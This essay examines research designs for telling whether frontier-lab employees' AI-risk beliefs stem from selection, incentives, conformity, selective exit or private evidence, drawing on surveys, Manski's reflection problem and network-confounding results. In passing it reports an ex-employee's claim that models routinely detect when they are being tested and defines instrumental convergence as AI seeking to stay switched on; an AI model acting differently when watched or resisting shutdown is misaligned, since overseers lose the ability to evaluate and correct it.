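# Research designs for separating selection from influence in AI lab employees' beliefs about AI risk

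## Four explanations for what lab employees believe about AI risk

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. Employees of these labs disagree with one another, and with outsiders, about how dangerous AI is. A person's risk belief is their estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or of how hard a catastrophe is to prevent.

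Some lab employees have given numerical estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models act as people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The usual comparison from outside the labs is a repeated survey of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences and journals. In the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers, the median estimate for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5% or 10%, depending on the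 wording (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). In the 2024 round, more than half of 1,580 respondents, most of them academics, gave at least 10%, according to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

Hubinger and Nanda chose to speak up, so their figures are weak evidence about the typical employee. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote that concern there generally rises with seniority. In a comment on Kovarik's post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who posts as leogao guessed that the vast majority of colleagues do not treat extinction from AI as a serious prospect. It is therefore unclear whether lab employees as a group worry more or less than outsiders, and the answer may differ by lab and by seniority.

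### The four explanations

In a hypothetical example, four engineers at one lab each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%, while engineers elsewhere with the same training put it at 10%.

Ana already said 3% when she applied. She found the work exciting and the warnings overblown, while a university friend who took the warnings seriously turned down the same offer. This is selection, where differences in belief exist before people join the lab. It would also be selection if the recruiters had preferred Ana because she seemed untroubled.

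An incentive effect is a change of belief that comes from having money, status or a career at stake. Ben, for example, put the risk from AI at 10% when he joined his lab. Most of his savings are now in company shares, his reputation rests on models he helped to build, and over three years he has found the reassuring arguments steadily more persuasive. He may sincerely believe them because he read the reassuring papers more carefully than the alarming ones.

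Chloe was also at 10% when she joined, as a contractor with no shares. Her teammates and manager roll their eyes at talk of catastrophe. She stopped bringing it up and eventually stopped believing it. Conformity is change that comes from wanting to agree, or to be seen to agree, with colleagues and leaders. If Chloe had only learned to keep quiet, her reported belief (what she tells a survey, an employer or the public) would have dropped to 3% while her held belief (what she thinks) stayed at 10%.

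Dev spent his first year testing an unpublished method for catching deceptive behaviour in models, and it worked far better than he had expected. He lowered his estimate of the risk from 10% to 3% because of private evidence, which is information about AI that only insiders have and that would justify a change of belief. An outsider who saw Dev's results should lower their estimate too.

An employee's beliefs are likely to have more than one of these explanations. Someone can join with a low estimate of AI risk, receive shares, make friends on the team and see encouraging test results, all in the same year.

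### Selective exit

A lab's average belief about AI risk can also change without any individual changing their mind, if the people who leave hold different beliefs from those who stay. This is called selective exit. Suppose that five members of a ten-person team put the risk at 20% and five put it at 5% (invented figures), so that the average is 12.5%. If three of the members who put it at 20% resign, the average among the remaining seven falls to about 9.3%.

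Some lab employees who worry about AI risk do leave. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late summer 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that humanity may not survive the transition to AI agents smarter than any living person. leogao reports that people at OpenAI who care a great deal about the danger often become very stressed and leave, largely because of the stress. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, appealed directly to researchers at the labs to leave. If many did, the average estimate of the risk inside the labs would fall, and an observer who tracked only that average might conclude that insiders had seen something reassuring.

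Exit can also raise the average level of concern about AI risk among the employees who remain. For example, leogao guesses that highly competent people who care mainly about money quit after a few years to retire or found a company. Their departure would have this effect if they worry less than their colleagues.

### Influence is not the same as bias

Influence is any change in belief caused by working at the lab, whether it makes the belief more or less accurate. Incentive effects, conformity and private evidence are all forms of influence, but selection and selective exit are not. A researcher who showed that a year at a lab lowers people's estimates of the risk from 10% to 3% would have shown influence, but would not know whether the lab had misled or informed its staff. The cause of a belief also does not determine whether it is accurate. If the true risk were 3%, owning shares would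 have led Ben to the right answer by accident.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, much of it on AI risk, faced this problem when he took a job at Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he lists ways the move might distort his views: the company could be something of an echo chamber, he could come to rely on the salary, and equity could make him reluctant to hurt the business. He had already published many of his core views, and he planned to keep talking to people who saw AI differently and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But he declined to commit in advance "to learning nothing that moves my worldview closer to that of other staff".

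That seems the right policy for a person who wants true beliefs, but it leaves an outside observer with little evidence about why those beliefs change. If Carlsmith's estimates drift towards those of his colleagues, he may well experience the drift as learning, whether it was caused by good evidence or by social influence.

### Each force can raise or lower estimates

All four invented engineers ended up less worried than outsiders. The same forces can produce the opposite gap.

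Selection lowers a lab's average level of worry about AI risk when worried people refuse to join, and leogao says that many refuse to join OpenAI. But worry is also a reason to apply. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2023), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from the premise that reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe is among the world's most pressing problems, and is written for readers considering whether to work on it from inside a lab. Carlsmith, a recruit of this kind, describes himself as substantially more worried about extinction from misaligned AI than the median view at Anthropic.

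Incentives are usually suspected of making people more optimistic about AI risk. Bengio writes that for years he minimised his colleagues' warnings and fell into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He was an academic at the time, so the incentive cannot have been shares in a frontier lab. Critics of the labs suspect the reverse, that employees talk about extinction because it advertises how powerful the product is and so raises the company's valuation. This is mainly a charge about the beliefs people report, which may differ from the ones they hold. Alexander responds that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The date is good evidence that Amodei's belief did not originate in financial incentives, but it doesn't show how those incentives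 have affected his belief since, or how they affect employees who joined later.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, is also a counterexample to the advertising theory. He left two months before he would have owned any of his shares, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had nothing more to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. However, he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

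The effect of conformity depends on what the people around an employee think. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's write-up of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview on Silicon Valley culture, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label there, although technical safety researchers seem more insulated from the stigma. A newcomer to a team of worried safety researchers could become worried through the same process that led Chloe to stop worrying.

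Daily contact with models can reassure employees, as it did Dev, or alarm them. Coxon told Mills that models' ability to detect when they are being tested was once science fiction but is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". It is debatable how far this counts as private evidence. If outsiders could read about the same behaviour in published safety reports, Coxon experienced it more vividly than they did but had no more information about it.

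These forces can work in opposite directions and cancel out. A lab whose employees are, on average, as worried as outsiders might still have recruited unusually worried people and then calmed them down.

### What researchers say about the divide

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked people on both sides similar questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports their interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and five came from other firms and from nonprofits. The interviews covered whether AI systems will come to do AI research themselves, and whether this would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than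 the last.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have shared this concern. Lab researchers and academics differed on how likely explosive progress is. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that only new ideas could remove. The participants who expressed minimal concern were largely academics. The four former lab employees held mixed views. Everyone still at a frontier company described regular conversations at work about AI that improves itself, while one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

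Between them, the participants offered all four explanations. Lab researchers mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, which is selection. More sceptical participants pointed to incentives, saying that labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. One lab researcher was impressed that leaders talk openly about the dangers and encourage staff to think about them. That openness might produce conformity, or it might just be how evidence circulates in a well-run workplace. A former lab employee attributed the difference to first-hand experience of progress. He said people inside the labs remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections "just turned out to be false".

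If selection explains why lab employees are deep believers, they may have been credulous, or they may have understood the evidence sooner than their colleagues did and joined a lab because of it.

The interviews also give reason to doubt that academics are a neutral baseline. A professor called scepticism a cultural habit of academia, where people who do not criticise seem to know too little. A doctoral student said that anyone there who raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought that academics feared for their funding. Conformity and incentives may therefore lower academics' estimates as well as shift those of lab employees, so a gap between the two groups could result from pressures on either one.

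Field and colleagues set out to collect reasons, and their study is better suited to that than to measurement. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts and referrals, Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, and the interviewers asked people how worried they were but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The study establishes that people who know these institutions find all four explanations credible, but it doesn't show how much of the gap each one accounts for.

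### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

Selection affects more than survey averages. Kovarik asks how a company could gamble with the world even if all its employees were decent people. He starts with a company that pursues only its financial interests, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it. This company would choose a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit attached, over the certain loss of 20% of its market share. Its employees would presumably object if they knew the odds.

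A company can avoid this objection by hiring people who won't raise it. The true risk is 10%, but people's estimates vary. If the company hires only those who think the risk is low enough to accept, its staff will sincerely and mistakenly believe that the gamble is fine. In an invented example, five applicants estimate the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%, which averages to the correct 10%. The company hires the two whose estimates are below 6%. The average among its staff is then 3.5%, because it hired no one whose overestimate would offset their underestimates.

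Kovarik thinks selective hiring could happen without anyone planning it. A preference for people untroubled by AI risk could be part of a criterion as vague as "culture fit". He also recognizes that this makes the claim hard to refute, because its proponents can answer any negative finding by proposing a more indirect mechanism. The claim is worth testing only if they say beforehand what would count against it, such as a finding that hired and rejected applicants hold the same beliefs.

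The testimony from OpenAI fits Kovarik's outcome better than it fits deliberate screening. leogao says that people who worry about AI risk mostly remove themselves, by not applying or by leaving, and that the company has fired at most one person for acting on such beliefs.

A more serious difficulty is that employees can go along with a gamble even if they think the risk is high. Another commenter under the post observed that staff at many AI companies believe their own employer would use its power better than whichever rival replaced it. Someone who believes this can help build the technology while thinking it gravely dangerous. Carlsmith reasons similarly, as he is more worried than most of his new colleagues but expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. Having worried employees therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will be cautious, and a company's willingness to take risks is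 poor evidence of what its employees believe.

Legislators, journalists and others who hear insiders' estimates have to decide how much weight to give them. They have reason to move towards those estimates if insiders have private evidence, and to discount them if incentives or conformity influenced the insiders. If selection contributed to the agreement among employees, a thousand who agree may count as far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

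## Why a one-time survey cannot separate the explanations

The simplest way to compare lab employees with outsiders is to ask both groups the same question in the same month and subtract one average from the other. The result combines the job's effect on employees' answers with any difference that would have existed had they never taken the job, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

### What the gap is made of

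Statisticians handle this problem by defining two possible beliefs for each person. Y(1) is the risk belief the person would hold today if employed at a lab, and Y(0) is the one they would hold today if employed elsewhere. The effect of the job on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect directly, because each person is either at a lab or not, so only one of the two beliefs can be observed.

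A survey of staff and outsiders measures the following gap:

Gap = (average Y(1) among staff) − (average Y(0) among outsiders)

The survey has no figure for the average Y(0) among staff, which is what today's employees would believe if they had never joined. Subtracting that quantity and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged, but splits it into two parts:

Gap = [(average Y(1) among staff) − (average Y(0) among staff)] + [(average Y(0) among staff) − (average Y(0) among outsiders)]

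The first bracket is influence, meaning the average effect of the job on those who took it. The second is selection, the difference that would have existed without the job. This split is arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the beliefs.

Suppose outsiders put the risk of catastrophe at 12% on average, while people who joined a lab averaged 26% before they joined and average 20% now. Selection contributed +14 points (26 − 12) and influence contributed −6 (20 − 26). A one-time survey would show only the total, that staff are 8 points more worried than outsiders. That gap has the wrong sign as an estimate of influence, so a journalist who used it that way could reasonably but wrongly write that seeing AI up close is alarming.

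The split depends on the 26%, which a one-time survey doesn't measure. An analyst who has only the 12% and the 20% knows only that the missing average is between 0% and 100%. The effect of the job could be anything from +20 points to −80, with selection making up the difference. Ruling out even the absurd extremes takes outside knowledge. Interviewing ten times as many people would make the 12% and the 20% more precise but wouldn't help estimate the missing average.

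Analysts often try to estimate the missing number by comparing staff with outsiders of the same age, education and occupation. This works if those characteristics capture every reason the two groups' beliefs would have differed anyway. They probably don't, because two engineers with the same degree may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that may be why only one of them applied. An analyst could also ask employees what they believed before they joined, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make influence look smaller than it was.

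Y(0) is what the joiners would believe today if they worked elsewhere, so even a reliable record of the 26% they believed at some earlier date would not quite measure it. Suppose that public events since then would have lowered their estimates by 4 points in any job. Without the lab, they would now be at 22%, so influence would be −2 points and selection +10.

Selective exit adds a third term. The people who answer a staff survey are those who joined and have not left, so the calculation needs to distinguish everyone who ever joined from those who remain:

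- Selection = (average Y(0) among all joiners) − (average Y(0) among outsiders)
- Influence = (average Y(1) among all joiners) − (average Y(0) among all joiners)
- Selective exit = (average Y(1) among remaining staff) − (average Y(1) among all joiners)

The three terms add up to the gap. For someone who has left, Y(1) means the belief that person would hold today if they had stayed. If the most worried joiners resigned, the exit term is negative and could account for some or all of the −6 in the example. A survey of current staff cannot detect this because it excludes those who left.

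### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2026 Anthropic ran a comparison of this kind. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Among people who already use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of other users said it cuts the time a task takes by at least three quarters.

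*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, describes how Anthropic collected the answers. The staff figures come from an internal poll of 1,334 employees from all departments, and Anthropic did not weight their answers. In the same month, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population.

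The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future. The report's economists also fed each person's answers into a model of the economy. The median US adult's answers implied US output growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%.

None of this measures beliefs about risk. Park lists five subjects on which the survey collected expectations, and catastrophe is not among them: what AI will be capable of, how widely employers will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. Expecting rapid progress is also a poor proxy for worry. One employee might fear a Nobel-level AI in 2030 because it leaves little time to prepare, while another might welcome it because it could help make later systems safe.

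*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a late-2025 survey in which 51,993 Americans rated their worry about 20 possible harms, including AI "going rogue". If Anthropic asked its staff the same questions, it could measure any gap between staff and the public in worry about AI risk, in addition to the gap in expectations about progress.

The two polls differed in ways that could have affected the gap. US adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis dropped those answers. Employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. If the Nobel question had the highest "don't know" rate, 21%, counting all those answers as no would lower the public figure from 39% to 31%, and counting them all as yes would raise it to 52%. Public opinion was also moving. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613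 adults in September, the 39% had become 44%. Neither problem comes close to removing the 52-point gap.

The survey cannot show how much of the 52-point gap comes from selection and how much from influence. Suppose that 85% of these employees (an invented figure) would have expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 even if they had never worked at Anthropic. Selection would then account for 46 points and influence for 6. If the figure were 45%, selection would account for 6 points and influence for 46, but the survey results would be the same.

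US adults are also a distant comparison group, since few of them could have gotten a job at Anthropic. Engineers at other technology companies would be a closer comparison. Surveying them would show how much of the 52-point difference comes from comparing technical workers with everyone else, but not whether Anthropic's engineers already differed from other engineers before they were hired.

### Reading experience into the results

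Sacher and colleagues found one similarity between staff and the public. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was nearly equal in strength. According to Park, the report's interpretation is that the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, but do not seem to have different theories of the labour market.

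The similarity is decent evidence for the first half of that interpretation but no evidence for the second. If Anthropic had simply hired people who already expected rapid progress but reasoned about unemployment like everyone else, the two groups would show the same link and the same gap.

There is separate evidence that staff have had a lot of experience to learn from. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, AI agents working interactively with staff were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. Comparing employees with their earlier selves removes fixed differences between them, such as talent or enthusiasm, so this design is stronger than a comparison of two groups on one date. The study makes it more plausible that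 employees learned something from their work, but it does not show how far their expectations moved as a result, because it measured only output.

Anthropic's *Economics* page lists a companion article titled "Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future". "Shapes" is a causal verb. In the formula, it means the first bracket is not zero, and supporting it would require an estimate of what the same employees would have expected in another job. The August survey provides no such estimate, so it supports only the weaker claim that people who work at the frontier have different expectations. The causal claim may well be true, since it would be surprising if daily work with AI agents had no effect on what people expect of them, but the survey doesn't establish that effect or its size.

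Anthropic's survey of the American public found two similar patterns, which the company explained differently. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use it at all. Anthropic suggested that hands-on experience might make workers more skilled with AI or show them its limits, though it said other factors probably played a part. This is mainly an explanation by influence. The survey also found that the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried about every harm listed. Anthropic favored selection as the explanation for this, writing that the result "probably reflects differences in the outlook of early adopters". Nearly two thirds of these heavy users described themselves as early to take up new technology, compared with 30% of the public.

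Each explanation is reasonable, but each would also explain the other finding. Daily users at work may already have been optimists, and what heavy users saw may have reassured them. The analysts chose between the explanations by judging which seemed more plausible.

### Knowledge and worry among AI experts

The same ambiguity affects research on AI experts' beliefs about catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and around 9% were AI safety researchers.

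Participants rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it a fair amount or well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The people who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

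Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, learning about AI safety makes people more worried. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think advanced AI is a century away. This is selection into reading rather than into a company, and it predicts the same correlation between knowing the literature and being worried. The sample gives more reason to suspect selection, since most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which presumably attracts people who are already concerned about AI. Field also acknowledges that people interested in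 safety may have been more likely to respond.

The survey included a small experiment that could in principle separate selection from influence. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage chosen at random from four, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Because the passages were assigned at random, a person's earlier interest in safety could not explain a difference between the groups.

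Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that experts are calm only because they are uninformed, since only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Years of study or work on AI safety could still change people's minds. The experiment does show that a survey can provide evidence about influence only if some participants have an experience that others lack, for reasons unrelated to what they already believed.

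### Agreement within a team

A study that established influence would still have to separate conformity from private evidence. Researchers trying to do this face what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). The name comes from the example of a person and their mirror image moving almost together. An observer who did not know how mirrors work could not tell which was causing the other to move.

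Manski listed three reasons why members of a group might behave alike. They might respond to one another's behaviour, which in the case of beliefs means conformity. They might respond to one another's backgrounds, as when an engineer becomes more worried because the team includes several philosophers. Or they might be similar people or face the same circumstances. Selection belongs to this last category, and so does private evidence that the whole team has seen.

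A simplified version of the model shows the difficulty. Suppose that each member's risk belief follows this rule:

Belief = a + b × (team average) + personal differences

The number *b* is the strength of conformity, and *a* stands for everything the members have in common, such as their training and the test results they have all read. Personal differences cancel out across the team, so averaging both sides gives team average = *a* + *b* × (team average), which means team average = *a* / (1 − *b*).

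A hypothetical team averages 6%. This would happen if *b* were 0 and *a* were 6%, meaning that nobody conformed and the shared evidence and background led everyone to about 6%. It would also happen if *b* were 0.5 and *a* were 3%, or if *b* were 0.9 and *a* were only 0.6%. In the last case, the members would have raised one another's estimates to ten times what their shared evidence and background supported. The team's survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

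Collecting data on many teams and testing whether people's beliefs follow those of their team can't separate the explanations, because they always will. In a standard regression of each person's belief on their team's average, the slope is exactly 1 whatever the value of *b*, because the average is made up of the same beliefs it is supposed to predict. Adding data on members' backgrounds doesn't solve the problem in Manski's linear model, since backgrounds and circumstances together determine the team average, which then carries no separate information.

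Researchers can separate the explanations by finding something that changes the beliefs of some members of a group and has no direct effect on the others. If a private briefing changed one member's beliefs, and colleagues who learned nothing of its contents then shifted in the same direction, their shift would be evidence of conformity.

### Friends who were alike already

Data on who talks to whom would not by themselves solve this problem. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, by Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas (2011), proves that merely observing a network, even at several points in time, cannot in general separate homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, from contagion, which is influence between friends. If conformity is at work, an employee's belief should move towards those of their friends after the friends' beliefs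 move, but that pattern is not enough to show conformity.

Two invented employees, Eli and Farah, became friends because they both trust experiments more than theoretical arguments. In March, Farah reads encouraging test results and lowers her estimate of the risk from 15% to 8%. Eli is busy with a product launch, so he reads the same results in June and then makes the same change. They never discuss the subject. A researcher with a complete record of their friendship and beliefs would see Farah's change followed by Eli's, and would probably conclude that she had persuaded him.

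The proof generalises this example. A hidden trait affects both who becomes friends with whom and how people's beliefs develop. When a researcher looks at pairs of friends, Farah's past belief carries information about her hidden trait, which carries information about Eli's because they are friends. Eli's trait helps to predict his future belief. Farah's past belief therefore predicts Eli's future belief even if she has no influence on him. Controlling for Eli's past belief doesn't generally remove the problem, because that belief reveals his trait only imperfectly.

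Some network researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships to tell influence from similarity. If Eli names Farah as a friend and she does not name him, she should influence him more than he influences her, whereas similarity would seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas constructed a case in which the one-sided pattern appeared without any influence.

Their result depends on the trait being hidden. If a study measured every trait that affects both friendships and beliefs, it could compare pairs of friends with equally similar pairs who are not friends. If the friends' beliefs were still more alike, that would be evidence of influence. At a lab, the list of traits would be long, including temperament, politics, academic background and earlier involvement with groups concerned about AI risk, and a researcher could never be certain that it was complete.

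Repeated surveys also have this limit. Following the same people over time can show that their beliefs changed after they joined a lab, but knowing who their friends are does not by itself show that the friends caused the change.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations do make different predictions about when beliefs change. The table below shows what should happen to held beliefs, compared with those of similar people who never worked at a lab, if each explanation operated alone. Reported beliefs may change differently, since a person who leaves a lab may become freer to speak without having changed their mind.

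No single column separates all the explanations. For instance, a difference that lasts after someone leaves could come from selection or from private evidence, and only a measurement from before hiring would show which. The predictions about incentives and conformity are less firm than the others, because someone who has spent five years defending a view may still believe it when they no longer have the financial incentive or the same colleagues.

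| Explanation | Before hiring | After hiring | After shares are sold | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Joiners already differ from similar people who do not join | No further change | No change | The original difference remains |
| Selective exit | No difference needed | Individuals do not change, but the staff average moves as people leave | Individuals do not change, but the average may move if selling makes it easier to leave | Leavers differ from stayers, and already did while employed |
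| Incentive effect | No difference, unless applicants already expect to profit | Beliefs move towards whatever benefits the employee, and further for those with more at stake | The change partly fades, though salary and career still matter | The change fades further, unless the person still holds shares or hopes to return |
| Conformity | No difference | Beliefs move towards those of the team, whether it is worried or calm | No change while colleagues stay the same | Beliefs move towards those of new colleagues |
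| Private evidence | No difference | Beliefs change when employees see the evidence, and outsiders shown it would change too | No change | The change lasts, and outsiders catch up if the evidence becomes public |

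## How to measure a belief that people may not state openly

In any study of lab employees' beliefs, a small change in a question's wording can shift the answers as much as a real change of belief would. Employees may also be less than candid, especially if they think a manager could read their answers.

### How the wording changes the answer

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers concerned existential risk, the risk that advanced AI will cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, so the 3.4% depends partly on how they defined those categories. A further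 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could fall into several.

AI Impacts instead asked a similar population for probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

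The two results are compatible, because a researcher who puts extinction at 10% may think a flood of AI-written misinformation is nearly certain and name that as the main worry. The UCL result therefore doesn't show that only 3% of researchers take extinction seriously, and the AI Impacts result doesn't show that extinction is their main worry.

Both surveys are now dated as records of opinion. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle summarizes the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 round is still useful as an experiment on how wording affects answers, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the extinction question. The first row below comes from the UCL survey, and the others come from that experiment.

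| What researchers had to answer | Result |
|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Probability that human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
| Probability that AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | Median 5% |

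Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Yet the question about losing control drew a higher median estimate than the general question, and AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine. If a study asked lab staff about losing control and outsiders about extinction from AI in general, staff could look twice as worried even if the two groups held identical beliefs.

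Adding a 100-year deadline did not change the median. Respondents may expect a catastrophe within a century if it comes at all, or they may pay little attention to dates. Answers about timing depend much more on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a gap of about 70 years between researchers' median dates for two similar milestones, machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of human work.

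The answer format can matter even more. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". They gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents, whose median answer was 5%, meant such tiny numbers, because someone who believed 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. That is a fair defence of the median, but it doesn't show which format comes closer to what people believe. A study of lab staff could randomly assign half the sample to each format and check whether the gap between staff and outsiders appears under both.

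Surveys that differ in several ways at once are very hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, while AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, people picked a range instead of typing a number, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

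### Industry, academia and the people who decline

The choice of question also affects whether industry and academia seem to disagree. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about the same share of UCL survey respondents in each group named existential risk. But when the same survey asked whether they agreed that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, researchers in firms were more likely than academics to agree.

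The finding of no difference is also weaker than it sounds. Industry and government together made up 23% of the sample, so 3.4% of the industry respondents would be at most about 29 people. Chance alone could move a count that small by more than a third in either direction. Most of the industry respondents presumably did not work at frontier labs, so the result is little evidence about employees at OpenAI or Anthropic.

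Each team has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own 2023 survey. The UCL paper gives 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of the 99,516 invitations.

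Some people decline a survey because they object to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 AI Impacts survey and refused to take it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If sceptics refuse more often than worried researchers do, the published median risk estimate is too high. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result, but it doesn't rule out bias from the absence of sceptics like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and object to the survey's premise.

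Answers may also depend on who is asking. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a small survey of people working on AI risk, organised by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. A discussion of the survey considers whether respondents leaned towards the organiser's known views. Lab employees surveyed by their own employer have more at stake than those respondents did.

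### Splitting risk into parts

One number for "AI risk" combines several beliefs that can move separately. A survey could ask instead for the probability of each step towards a catastrophe, assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

1. Powerful AI arrives by 2040.
2. Alignment fails, so the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.
3. Safeguards, such as monitoring and the ability to shut systems down, fail to contain it.
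4. Society does not recover.

Multiplying the four gives the probability of a catastrophe by this route. In an invented example, an outsider and a lab employee both arrive at 5%:

Outsider: 50% × 40% × 50% × 50% = 5%

Employee: 80% × 50% × 25% × 50% = 5%

The employee expects powerful AI sooner and thinks alignment is harder, but trusts the safeguards more. A survey that asked only for an overall risk estimate would find no difference between the two people.

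Separate estimates for each part also help to distinguish the explanations. Dev, the invented engineer who tested a method for catching deceptive models, saw evidence about safeguards. If his estimates for alignment and recovery also became more reassuring that year, the test results can't fully explain the change.

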